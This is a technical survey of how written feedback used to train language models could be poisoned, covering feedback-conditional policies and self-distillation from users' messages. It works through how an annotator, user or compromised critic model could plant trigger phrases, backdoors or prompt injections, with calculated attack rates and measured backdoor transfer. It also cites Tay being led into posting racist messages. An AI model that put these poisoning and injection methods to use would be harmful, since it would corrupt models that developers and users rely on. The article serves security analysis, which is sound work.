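# Poisoning and prompt injection through the written feedback that trains language models

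## How written feedback enters training, and who could tamper with it

Written feedback is natural-language comment on a language model's output that developers use to train the model. It may come from a person, another model, or a software tool such as a compiler. Developers have usually reduced these comments to a number before training on them. Since about 2022, researchers have also built methods that use the words themselves, and by 2026 at least one company was using such a method on a commercial product. Anyone who can write some of those words can influence the trained model, and could plant an instruction or a lasting bias in it.

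### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes how developers turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of its own answers, marked with the one people preferred. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to score responses, then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Finally, where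 a program can check the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or tests pass, developers use that check as the reward.

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which developers compute token by token, leaving out any tokens they choose. The policy learns to produce the tokens included in the loss. Excluded tokens can still influence the predictions that come after them. Most of what an attacker can achieve through written feedback depends on which tokens the loss includes.

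### Why developers want to keep the words

Converting a written comment to a score discards most of its content. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant answer and one of a compact answer full of typos, which might both be scored 0.8. Users' comments are often mixed or unsure, so any score for them is somewhat arbitrary. Scores from different tasks also lack a common scale, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard coding task.

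Scores are also uninformative when a problem is too hard. In GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the policy attempts each question several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group average. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing. Even then, an error message that names the crashing line provides information.

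Written feedback can improve training more than scores alone, but the measured gains vary by task. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a much larger Qwen model as critic (the person or model that writes the feedback). On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, first-try accuracy rose from 5.8% to 37.3% with scores alone, and to 80.2% and 88.0% with two methods that used the critic's text. The gain over scores was much smaller on the MATH500 problem set, where the text methods reached 54.8% and 56.7%, against 52.6% for scores. The first text method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a bare sentence stating whether the answer was correct, so the critique's content accounted for some of the improvement. Developers benefit from feedback that can explain an error,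 but the same free text gives an attacker room to insert instructions.

### A short history

Early experiments tested whether models could use written feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gave GPT-3 models a sentence and feedback naming offensive words to remove, and only the largest models did this at a useful rate. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues reported that the largest GPT-3 model produced exact matches 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next largest. They then built a training method on this ability. A person critiques a summary, a model writes five revisions using the critique, a model picks the revision that best incorporates it, and the developers fine-tune the policy to produce that revision directly. When the researchers added a reward model to pick the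 best of 64 outputs, human judges preferred the results to human-written summaries about half the time.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, dropped the revision step. They put a worse and a better answer into one training sequence, each with a phrase marking its quality, and at deployment they prompted the model with the favourable phrase. They generated the phrases by filling in fixed templates from ratings, so nobody could have inserted free text, although they noted that open-ended comments would work in principle.

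Luo and colleagues introduced free text to this line of work with their feedback-conditional policy, which trains on whatever the critic wrote. In January 2026 Hübotter and colleagues published a method in which the policy acts as its own teacher when shown the feedback. It relies on self-distillation, which trains a model to act without some context as it would if it saw that context, an idea they trace to a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues. On a set of competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% against 41.2% for GRPO, though it could fall behind GRPO on weaker models. Two months later, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ordinary users' replies.

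Theory has lagged somewhat behind practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proved that, under the usual self-distillation losses, moving a policy towards a better-scoring teacher is not guaranteed to improve the policy. It proposed a different loss that does guarantee improvement under standard assumptions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had already used self-distillation to train its Composer 2.5 model. It inserted short written hints at the points where the model could have behaved better, and used the hinted model as the teacher.

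### Four routes, and where the loss falls

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods along a spectrum, from those that preserve the full critique to those that compress it to one number. For security, it is more useful to classify methods by where the feedback text appears and which tokens the loss is computed on. We can then use the methods' formulas to predict what happens to an instruction hidden in the feedback. These predictions are based on analysis, with experimental support only where an experiment is named.

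**As a condition in the prompt.** A condition is text that developers place in the prompt during training so that the model learns to behave differently when that text is present. Luo and colleagues maximise log π(o | x, c), the log-probability of the response o given the request x and critique c. They compute the loss only on the response, and Liu and colleagues likewise mask out the feedback tokens. In data collected beforehand, the response was written before the critique, so it cannot have obeyed an instruction hidden there. The policy only learns to associate the instruction with the response it accompanies, so an attacker gains most by choosing which responses get the planted text. In a second phase, however, Luo and colleagues have the policy answer with a favourable critique already in its prompt, and then train on the answer. The policy could obey an instruction inside that critique.

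**As context for a teacher copy.** Here the policy answers first and the feedback arrives afterwards. The same model then receives request and feedback together, and recomputes how likely each token of the original answer now looks. Training moves the policy, which sees only the request, towards those revised probabilities. For a single token the signal is

log π(token | request, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | request, earlier tokens).

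Suppose a token has a probability of 2% without the feedback and 40% with it. The difference in log probability is log 20, about 3.0, and training makes the token more likely. The loss is computed at every position in the answer but not on the feedback. But the teacher has the feedback in its prompt and may obey an instruction in it, and the policy then learns to act that way even when the instruction is absent. Of the four routes, this one seems the most direct way for a sentence in the feedback to become a general habit.

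Variants differ in how much they check the effect of poisoned feedback. Neither Hübotter and colleagues nor Kleine Buening and colleagues include a reward term in the loss, so the loss doesn't check whether the feedback improved the teacher's predictions. Song and colleagues have the teacher write a whole new answer and weight it by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. This should keep the model from learning a hidden instruction that ruins the answer, but not one that leaves the reward intact. The older method of Scheurer and colleagues is also a variant, with the loss computed on a chosen revision. It chooses the revision by asking a model whether the feedback was incorporated, which by design favours compliance with whatever the annotator wrote.

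**Feedback can also be the input to a program that rewrites a prompt or skill file.** The weights stay fixed, so no loss falls on any token. A model reads the feedback and edits a text that the deployed model will later receive as instructions. A hidden instruction has to influence the editing model and end up in the file, and the deployed model may then obey it on every task. People can read the file and delete the line, though. How well this use of feedback works depends on the task. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the text-only method, Feedback Descent, scored 5.5% on the logic puzzles, no better than the untrained model, but clearly beat GRPO on one of two creative-writing tests. This route can also overlap with the teacher route. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), a model condenses feedback into a lasting "playbook"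 of lessons that is added to the teacher's prompt, so a bad lesson could move from the playbook into the weights.

**Written feedback can also serve as text to imitate or be turned into a score.** In critique fine-tuning, the policy learns to write the critique itself, with the loss on c, given x and o. Song and colleagues use the same objective as a side task. If the critiques contain a hidden instruction, the policy would learn to reproduce it when writing critiques. That matters if developers later let the model critique and revise its own work, as Song and colleagues do at test time. When feedback is turned into a score, the policy never receives the critic's words. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge which of an agent's actions were productive, trained a small model on those yes-or-no verdicts, and had the agent imitate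 the approved actions. A hidden instruction can act only on the model that issues the verdict, but if it corrupts GPT-4's verdicts, the small model would keep reproducing the corrupted pattern after GPT-4 is no longer used.

| Role of the feedback text | Tokens that carry loss | Likely fate of a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the prompt | The response | The policy associates it with the accompanying response |
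| Context for a teacher copy | The response, or the teacher's revision | The teacher may obey it; the policy learns the result |
| Input to a rewriting program | None | It may enter the prompt or skill file, where the deployed model may obey it |
| Text to imitate | The critique | The policy learns to write it |
| Source of a score | The response, weighted or filtered by the score | It can sway the scorer; the policy never receives it |

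One experiment shows how much the placement of the loss matters, though it used poor feedback and involved no attacker. Luo and colleagues trained the same base model in two ways on the same kind of brief, general comments. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 28.8% when the model was conditioned on the comments, slightly above the base model's 27.0%, but fell to 9.1% when it was trained to imitate them. The placement can also change through a setting that few people would think of as a security choice. Scheurer and colleagues added a small loss on the prompt as well. Their prompt held only the Reddit post to be summarised, but in a method that puts critiques in the prompt, the same setting would train the policy to imitate them.

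### The vocabulary of attacks

*Data poisoning* means changing some of the training data to change what the trained model does. For example, an annotator might praise every summary that mentions a certain brand, hoping the model will start mentioning it. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls, so 50 such critiques among 10,000 make a rate of 0.5%. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

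A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound login pages but leave out the password check when a request names a particular software library. The missing check is the backdoor behaviour, and the library's name is the trigger. A trigger can also be more abstract, such as a sentence structure, and an attack can have no trigger at all, as in the brand example.

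*Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a model was meant to treat as data. For example, someone could add a line in white type to a web page, instructing any model that summarises the page to recommend a product. On its own, this affects one output, but it becomes a form of poisoning when that output, or a judgement of it, is used in training.

*Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If testers send 1,000 requests naming the library and 870 of the resulting login pages lack the password check, the rate is 87%. The rate means little without the model's performance on ordinary inputs, because a model that never checks passwords would score 100% but be easy to detect. Attackers who want to escape human inspection use *clean-label* poison, examples that look correct to a reader. An annotator can do this by praising only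 good summaries that mention the brand, since all of the praise is accurate.

### Who could write into the feedback

The **ordinary user** sees only one conversation, but writes both the request, which can contain a trigger, and the reply to the model's answer, which can serve as feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew about 50,000 training items from 14,000 logged conversations, using each follow-up message as feedback. A user of a live product can also test whether an attempt worked, and may be able to do so within hours. Cursor describes a process that updates its model's weights from implied user feedback and takes about five hours to turn data into a new version. The process needs large batches, which dilute any single user's influence, and Cursor runs a set of evaluations before each release.

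A **paid annotator** has fewer outputs to comment on but a more trusted position. Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators through a contractor and placed no restrictions on how they wrote the feedback. The same worker compared two summaries of a post, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal one. Annotators see the source text and the model's outputs, but normally not the finished model before release. Checking their feedback is also difficult. On selected comparisons, annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time, so dishonest feedback could pass for honest disagreement.

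A **dataset contributor** can write entire examples, including the request, response and critique. The contributor can therefore deliberately pair particular text with a particular response, which helps an attack by the condition route. The contributor can also see whatever the developers have published, often including the training recipe. Fendley and colleagues note that many poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which is a strong assumption for a closed laboratory but a mild one for an open project.

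A **compromised critic model** has the widest reach, since it may write the feedback on every example. Luo and colleagues got all their feedback from one model, GPT-5-nano. Given the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, it produced a casual user-style comment, a professional-style review and a score in a single reply. Someone could corrupt such a critic by tampering with its weights or with the prompt that sets its task. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that the feedback is "non-deceptive", though it may be crude.

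The **writer of the text being judged** writes no feedback. This attacker writes the document to be summarized or the web page an agent visits, and uses prompt injection to steer the critic that reads it. Tool output could be used in a similar way. The coding feedback in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments repeats the error message and the last input the program ran on, so in a less closed setting, whoever controls those strings could insert text into the teacher's prompt. Tayal and colleagues cite a 96.7% success rate for injection through tools against GPT-4o, but for an agent in use, not in training. The outside writer usually sees nothing of the training and may never learn that a critic processed the text. The policy also writes text that is judged, and training reinforces whatever it writes that gets a better verdict.

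## Training on critiques as conditions: the feedback-conditional policy

The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues is the most developed method that puts critiques into the prompt as conditions. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues had already conditioned a model's output on textual feedback. Luo and colleagues added a derivation from probability theory and a second, online stage of training.

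As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on this method. Most of the attacks in Tayal and colleagues' survey target agents in use, and the closest published attack on feedback, *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), targets the skill files that agents write for themselves. The method's exposure to attack can still be derived from its formulas, so the attack figures that follow are calculated rather than measured.

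### The distribution the policy learns

With x, o and c again standing for request, response and critique, the reference policy π_ref(o | x) is the model before this training. The critic is also a probability distribution: p_env(c | x, o) is the chance that the critic writes c after reading o. Luo and colleagues want the trained policy to match

P(o | x, c) = π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o) / Σ π_ref(o′ | x) · p_env(c | x, o′),

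where the sum runs over all possible responses o′. This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that the model wrote o, given that the critic wrote c.

Suppose the model gives a short, correct answer 10% of the time, and the critic gives the critique "correct and concise" to 60% of those answers and 5% of the rest. Short, correct answers with this critique then make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of all responses, and other responses with it make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Short, correct answers are thus 6 / 10.5, or 57%, of the responses that receive the critique. A policy that matches the target would write such an answer 57% of the time when its prompt contains "correct and concise", up from 10%.

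Developers can't sample from this distribution directly, because the critic can only judge a finished response and the model writes one token at a time. Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique, the target is also the solution to a standard reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is the log-probability of the critique, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. But computing that reward requires the exact probability that a critic would write a given sentence, which nobody can compute for a human. They therefore minimise the divergence between policy and target in the opposite direction, which requires only samples. This gives the objective described earlier, log π(o | x, c), averaged over the collected examples. Developers don't need to separate favourable critiques from unfavourable ones, and they also train the model on poor responses, each paired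 with the criticism it received.

The mathematical guarantee covers only critiques that could occur in the training data. For any other critique, the policy has to generalise from what it has learned about language. Someone who writes critiques for the training data can therefore teach the policy to respond to new phrases.

### Two stages of training

In the offline stage, Luo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model write eight answers to each problem. They dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer from each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano critiqued both answers and scored them from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained the policy on each answer, with its critique placed between two special markers at the start of the prompt.

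They also use the scores to select a pool of positive critiques, which serve as conditions in the later stages. In the online stage, they draw a critique from the pool for each of the 2,048 problems in a batch, put it in the prompt, and have the policy write four answers. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer. The policy then trains on the answer with the fresh critique as the condition, and the loss doesn't use the critique from the pool. If the prompt contains praise but the policy writes a muddled answer, training pairs that answer with the criticism it received.

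During evaluation, the researchers again draw a condition from the pool for each question. A feedback-conditional policy needs a critique in its prompt to perform well, whereas the methods of Song and colleagues use feedback only during training.

### How much the condition controls

After both stages, the policy averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on GPT-5-nano's scores. That gap is too small to rank the two methods. The feedback-conditional policy scored lower on the 2025 AIME competition problems (7.5% against 13.3%) and higher on Minerva-Math (45.8% against 42.3%). On three general reasoning benchmarks it averaged 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

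The critiques don't have to be expert. In a separate comparison, a model trained on casual comments in the style of ordinary users scored 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for one trained on professional-style reviews and 27.0% for the untrained model. This gives developers a reason to collect feedback cheaply from the public, which would also let more people write the conditions used in training.

Changing the condition alone can greatly change the policy's behaviour, and this result matters more for security. On MATH500, accuracy was 68.5% under a fully positive critique and 17.1% under a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. When the condition was "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", 74.3% of responses contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive condition. The policy used this description of a fault in an earlier answer as a specification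 for its next one.

This sensitivity comes from the training. Luo and colleagues gave the same critiques to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own assistant version of the model, and told it to expect its answer to receive them. With every critique, its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5% and it wrote no code.

### What a planted phrase teaches the policy offline

An attacker gains nothing by adding "recommend brand X" to randomly chosen critiques, because the responses were written before the critiques. Almost none of those responses mention the brand, so the policy would, if anything, learn to ignore the instruction.

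A more careful attacker would add a distinctive phrase only to critiques of responses that show a chosen behaviour, such as mentioning the brand. Suppose the behaviour appears in 1% of responses and the attacker writes 1% of all critiques. Out of a million responses, 10,000 show the behaviour. The attacker critiques 100 of those and adds the phrase to all 100 critiques.

The phrase's effect on the policy depends on how often honest critics use it. If they never do, every response paired with the phrase shows the behaviour, and a policy that matches the target will always produce the behaviour when the phrase is in its prompt. If honest critics use the phrase in 0.1% of their 990,000 critiques, it appears in 990 of them, about 10 of which concern responses with the behaviour. Including the poisoned critiques, the phrase then appears 1,090 times, 110 of them alongside the behaviour. The probability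 of the behaviour given the phrase is therefore about 10%, which is still ten times the base rate.

Ordinary praise gives the attacker much less influence. Suppose honest critics praise 10% of responses that show the behaviour and 50% of the others. With no attacker, 1,000 of the 496,000 praised responses show the behaviour, or 0.20%. If the attacker critiques some of the responses, praising all 100 of those that show the behaviour and none of the rest, the share rises only to 0.22%.

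| Condition in the prompt | Responses per million with this condition that show the behaviour | Other responses per million with this condition | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase that honest critics never use | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Phrase they use in 0.01% of critiques | 101 | 98 | 51% |
| Phrase they use in 0.1% of critiques | 110 | 980 | 10% |
| Ordinary praise, no attacker | 1,000 | 495,000 | 0.20% |
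| Ordinary praise, with the attacker | 1,090 | 490,050 | 0.22% |

With these numbers, the attacker would have to write about 29% of all critiques before praise stopped making the behaviour less likely. Praise is harder to poison than a rare phrase because hundreds of thousands of honest critiques determine what praise means to the policy, while the meaning of a rare phrase depends only on the few people who use it.

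The attacker also faces a trade-off, because the rarest phrases are the easiest to notice. Luo and colleagues instruct GPT-5-nano to use only evaluative adjectives and adverbs in its summaries, so an explicit command would stand out. An unusual compliment would be harder to notice, but honest critics would sometimes use it too.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker receives a random sample of responses and can recognise the behaviour in them.
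- The policy reacts to the phrase alone, although a real critique contains other words that also affect the response.
- The 1% base rate applies to the responses that critics see. Luo and colleagues keep one wrong answer for every right one, so a behaviour that accompanies mistakes could be more common in their training data than in normal use.
- Training brings the policy all the way to the target distribution.

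The last assumption is the most doubtful for a small attacker. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In pretraining, 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. When they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

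Luo and colleagues used a maths dataset of 251,000 problems, which gives at most 502,000 critiques at two per problem. An attacker who writes 1% of them would place the phrase about 50 times. That may well be too few, although the threshold probably varies with the behaviour and the type of training. A compromised critic that writes every critique could place it about 5,000 times. Honest data wouldn't necessarily dilute the phrase's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean, contrasting examples can strengthen a behaviour tied to a trigger.

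An attacker who writes only critiques can't change the requests or the responses, but research on image classifiers suggests that they might still be able to plant a backdoor. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), researchers changed 1,000 labels in a standard image dataset, 2% of the total, without altering the images. The trigger worked 99.4% of the time. The parallel is loose, because a classifier learns to predict its labels, while a feedback-conditional policy receives critiques as input.

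### How the phrase returns to the prompt

A learned link between a phrase and a behaviour has no effect until the phrase appears in a prompt. It can get there through the pool of positive critiques, which Luo and colleagues select by score. GPT-5-nano writes the score and the critique in the same reply, so a compromised critic could plant a phrase in a critique and give that critique a score high enough to enter the pool.

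The critic could also do damage without planting a phrase. If it gave high scores to negative critiques, they would enter the pool and be used as conditions when the model is deployed. Accuracy on MATH500 is 68.5% with positive critiques as conditions and 17.1% with negative ones, so if one critique in ten in the pool were negative, average accuracy would be 63.4%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

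The attacker who writes 1% of critiques would get a planted phrase into about one prompt in 5,000, if half of all critiques and all of the attacker's tagged ones enter the pool. In batches of 2,048 problems, the phrase would appear about once every two or three batches. But in a small, hand-picked pool of 200 critiques, a single planted one would reach one prompt in 200, both during online training and when the model is in use.

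Once the phrase is in the prompt, the policy might produce the behaviour because it learned the association offline or because it follows the phrase as an instruction. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when the critiques are wrong, and the condition about superfluous code shows that a passing remark can change most responses. However, the policy started from a base model and passed only 39.0% of a standard instruction-following test after both stages. Nobody has measured how often it would follow a command inside a critique.

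The online stage could also spread the behaviour to prompts that don't contain the phrase. When a planted condition produces the behaviour, the critic writes a new critique of the response, and the policy trains on the response under that critique. If the critic is honest and doesn't object to the behaviour, the new critique will often be ordinary praise. The policy then starts to associate the behaviour with ordinary praise, which is in most of its prompts.

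The size of this effect depends on the phrase's share of the pool. Suppose a compromised critic tagged every response that showed the behaviour during the offline stage, and an honest critic replaced it for the online stage. The tagged critiques are 1% of the total and, if the pool contains half of all critiques, 2% of the pool. Assume that the phrase always produces the behaviour, that the honest critic is equally likely to praise responses with and without it, and that the policy reaches its target in every round. After t rounds, the probability of the behaviour under ordinary praise is

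1 − 0.98^t,

which is 2% after one round, 18% after ten and 45% after thirty. Real training would move more slowly, since Luo and colleagues make only four small updates per batch. With a phrase in one pool entry out of 5,000, the probability would rise by less than one percentage point in thirty rounds.

An honest critic who dislikes the behaviour would largely stop it from spreading. If the critic praised it 10% of the time and other responses 50% of the time, the probability of the behaviour under ordinary praise would level off near 0.5%. The behaviours most likely to spread are therefore ones an honest critic would accept, such as a brand mention in an otherwise good answer.

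Honest criticism does less to break the link between the phrase and the behaviour. The loss is computed on the response given the fresh critique, so if an honest critic never uses the phrase, no further training example teaches the policy what to do when the phrase is present. The link would then weaken only if other changes in the model happened to disturb it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that a planted behaviour grew stronger when its trigger recurred in clean training prompts. In their experiments, however, the behaviour earned extra reward, and the feedback-conditional policy doesn't maximise a reward.

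### A loop that formed without an attacker

Many of the positive critiques in Luo and colleagues' experiments praised the answer for being concise. When the researchers used such critiques as conditions online, responses became shorter over time and the training loss became unstable. They suggest that this came from an accidental feedback loop, in which a prompt containing "concise" produces a short answer, the critic praises the answer for being concise, and training on that pair makes the next answers shorter still.

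The method's own formula predicts such a loop. After the offline stage, a response has probability proportional to π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o). If every online prompt then contains the same favourable critique and training reaches its target each time, every round multiplies in the critic's probability again. After T rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o)^(T+1).

Online training can turn a critic's mild preference into an almost absolute one in the policy. Suppose half of the original model's answers are short, and the critic calls 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones concise throughout training. Under the condition "concise", short answers would make up 67% of the policy's responses after offline training, 80% after one online round and 97% after four.

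A real pool contains many different critiques, which weakens the effect, because a trait compounds in this way only if much of the pool calls for it. This limits an attacker who uses a rare phrase. But a compromised critic could attach a common word of praise to a trait slightly more often than an honest critic would, and let the online stage amplify the difference. Each critique would look normal, and the attack would need no trigger.

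The researchers stopped the collapse by removing conditions about length, after which responses grew steadily longer. They could do this because response length is easy to plot during training and the word that caused the collapse was easy to guess. A gradual increase in mentions of one brand would not show up on a length or loss curve.

### Deceptive feedback and noisy feedback

Luo and colleagues did not test feedback that violates their "non-deceptive" assumption. In their formula, this assumption requires critiques to come from p_env, the distribution of the critic's honest reactions to the response. An attacker changes that distribution, and training then fits the changed version equally well.

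*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related method with incorrect feedback. The researchers trained an agent in a simple simulated world with comments on whether each of its past actions was right, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Training still worked when only 70% of the comments were accurate (guessing would give about 50%). The researchers credit a term in their loss that limits how far each update can move the policy, a term the feedback-conditional objective lacks.

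Other methods were more fragile. *MulFeRL* (2026) reports that feedback with the wrong verdict consistently made a trained model's revisions worse. In *FOSSIL* (2025), the performance of simulated robots trained with language feedback collapsed when researchers replaced the feedback with random English sentences. Robots that also received numerical rewards, and had learned to predict the feedback, kept 70% to 80% of their performance.

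All three experiments measured how well a model does its task when much of its feedback is bad. Random errors mostly cancel out because they don't favour any particular behaviour, and when they are frequent enough to cause harm, developers can see accuracy fall. The attacker in the Bayes example changes 100 critiques in a million, all in the same direction, and leaves the rest of the training signal unchanged. A policy could keep its full score on every maths benchmark and still produce the planted behaviour whenever the phrase appeared.

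## Learning from users' next messages by self-distillation

A phrase planted in the training data of a feedback-conditional policy has no effect until it appears in a prompt. Self-distillation removes this requirement because it trains a model to behave without the feedback as it would have behaved with it. The version by Hübotter and colleagues learns from feedback such as error messages and test results, while the version by Kleine Buening and colleagues learns from whatever a user types next. If a developer trains a shared model on users' next messages, anyone who can chat with the model can write training feedback for it. Microsoft faced a cruder version of this risk in March 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages, in many cases by telling it to repeat their words.

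As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on either method through users' messages. Experiments show how the training signal responds to different messages, and how training with a similar loss transfers backdoors from one model to another. The rest of the argument is based on the formulas.

### The same model, prompted twice

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had said YES or NO only. The method uses three pieces of text from this exchange: the conversation up to and including the request (x), the model's response (y) and the user's next message (o).

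The researchers then build a second prompt containing the conversation, the user's next message, and the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The same model, acting as the teacher, rescores the old answer under this prompt. "YES" remains probable but the words after it become less probable, so training lowers the probability of those words under the original prompt.

The researchers call the change in log probability for each token y_i its advantage:

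A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i).

Here y_<i stands for the tokens before y_i. The advantages of all the tokens in the answer sum to log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x). Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The formula comes from minimising the divergence, at every position in the answer, between the model without the message and the same model with it. An exact calculation would consider every token the model could have written at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token it wrote, and prove that this one-sample estimate gives the same update on average.

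Developers have good reason to want this method, since nobody has to label anything. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, training on 14,000 logged conversations raised Qwen3-4B's score from 37.9% to 46.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3% to 51.9%. However, Qwen3-4B lost about one point on a set of hard maths and coding prompts.

In their programming experiments, Hübotter and colleagues found that larger models gained more, which they attribute to larger models being better at using feedback in a prompt. That skill would presumably also make larger models better at following a hostile message, though nobody has tested this.

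### One token, worked through

Suppose a user asks a model to recommend a note-taking app. The model happens to pick Fernleaf, an invented app whose name we treat as a single token, after giving it a probability of 0.02. The advantage of that token depends on what the user types next. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| The user's next message | Probability of "Fernleaf" with the message in the prompt | Advantage |
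|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to recommend Fernleaf | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 3.0 |
| Asks an unrelated sum | 0.02 | log(0.02 / 0.02) = 0 |
| Complains that Fernleaf lost their notes | 0.005 | log(0.005 / 0.02) ≈ −1.4 |

After the first message, training pushes the probability of "Fernleaf" up from 0.02 towards 0.40 for people who ask the same question and send no such message. The probability may rise past 0.40, because the teacher in Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm is always the current model and so changes with the policy. The first message multiplied the odds of "Fernleaf" by about 33. If training raised the probability all the way to 0.40 and a second, identical message multiplied the odds by the same factor, the teacher's new probability would be 0.96.

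Real updates are far smaller than that, but they move the model in the same direction as long as the message keeps its influence. To keep training stable, Hübotter and colleagues use a teacher that lags behind the policy or stays partly tied to the original model, which should also slow this kind of escalation.

### From a message into the weights

Ordinary prompt injection depends on a model mistaking data for an instruction, whereas the second prompt tells the model to treat the user's message as guidance. A developer couldn't strip instructions out of the messages without losing feedback that the method learns from, such as "I said YES or NO only."

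An attacker would ask an ordinary question, then reply to the answer with a request for the behaviour they want. If the teacher copy complies, someone else who later asks a similar question could get the changed behaviour without seeing the attacker's message. To make a backdoor, the attacker would put a trigger in the question and rely on other users' conversations to keep the behaviour from spreading to questions without the trigger.

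Experiments already support the idea that training transfers the teacher's behavior into the model's weights, since the method's benefits depend on this transfer. Nobody has measured how often the teacher copy complies with a hostile message, or how much the resulting change affects answers to other people's questions.

The attacker could also be someone other than the user. People paste emails, web pages and error logs into their follow-up messages, and any instruction hidden in that text would enter the teacher's prompt too. Even a model trained to ignore injected instructions might still be vulnerable. *SecOPD* (2026) trains models to ignore them by using the same token-level method in reverse. The model answers a prompt that contains an injection, and a teacher that sees the clean prompt scores the answer. But the injections in that training appear in a field for untrusted data, whereas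 Kleine Buening and colleagues put the whole follow-up message in the user's own part of the prompt.

A message can also have a different effect from the one its meaning suggests. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with critiques from a larger one and plotted the advantage of each token. When the critic quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the advantages were overwhelmingly positive, so training would have reinforced the mistake. When the critic only confirmed that a solution was correct, without repeating it, the advantages were mostly negative.

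Kara and Ersoy suspect that the cause is induction heads, parts of the network that continue a piece of text the way it continued earlier in the prompt. Their evidence is a set of example solutions, and they did not study attacks. Still, their explanation suggests that a user could make the model more likely to produce a passage by quoting it at length in a message that a reviewer would take for an ordinary complaint.

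### The nearest measured attacks

Two experiments from late 2026 tested a closely related method, in which a separate teacher model scores each token of the student's answers. The attackers had planted a backdoor in the teacher's weights. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used uncommon words as triggers and worked them naturally into the prompts. When 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded on the student 31.7% to 71.7% of the time, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, the success rate reached 89.2% for one pair.

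Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing every harmful answer that the student produced during training, and the attack success rate still rose with the share of triggered prompts. The student learned the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities, which differed between triggered and clean prompts. When the researchers averaged out that difference, the gap in the student's behaviour almost vanished. Self-distillation from feedback could not use this remedy on the messages themselves, because the policy learns only from the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the message.

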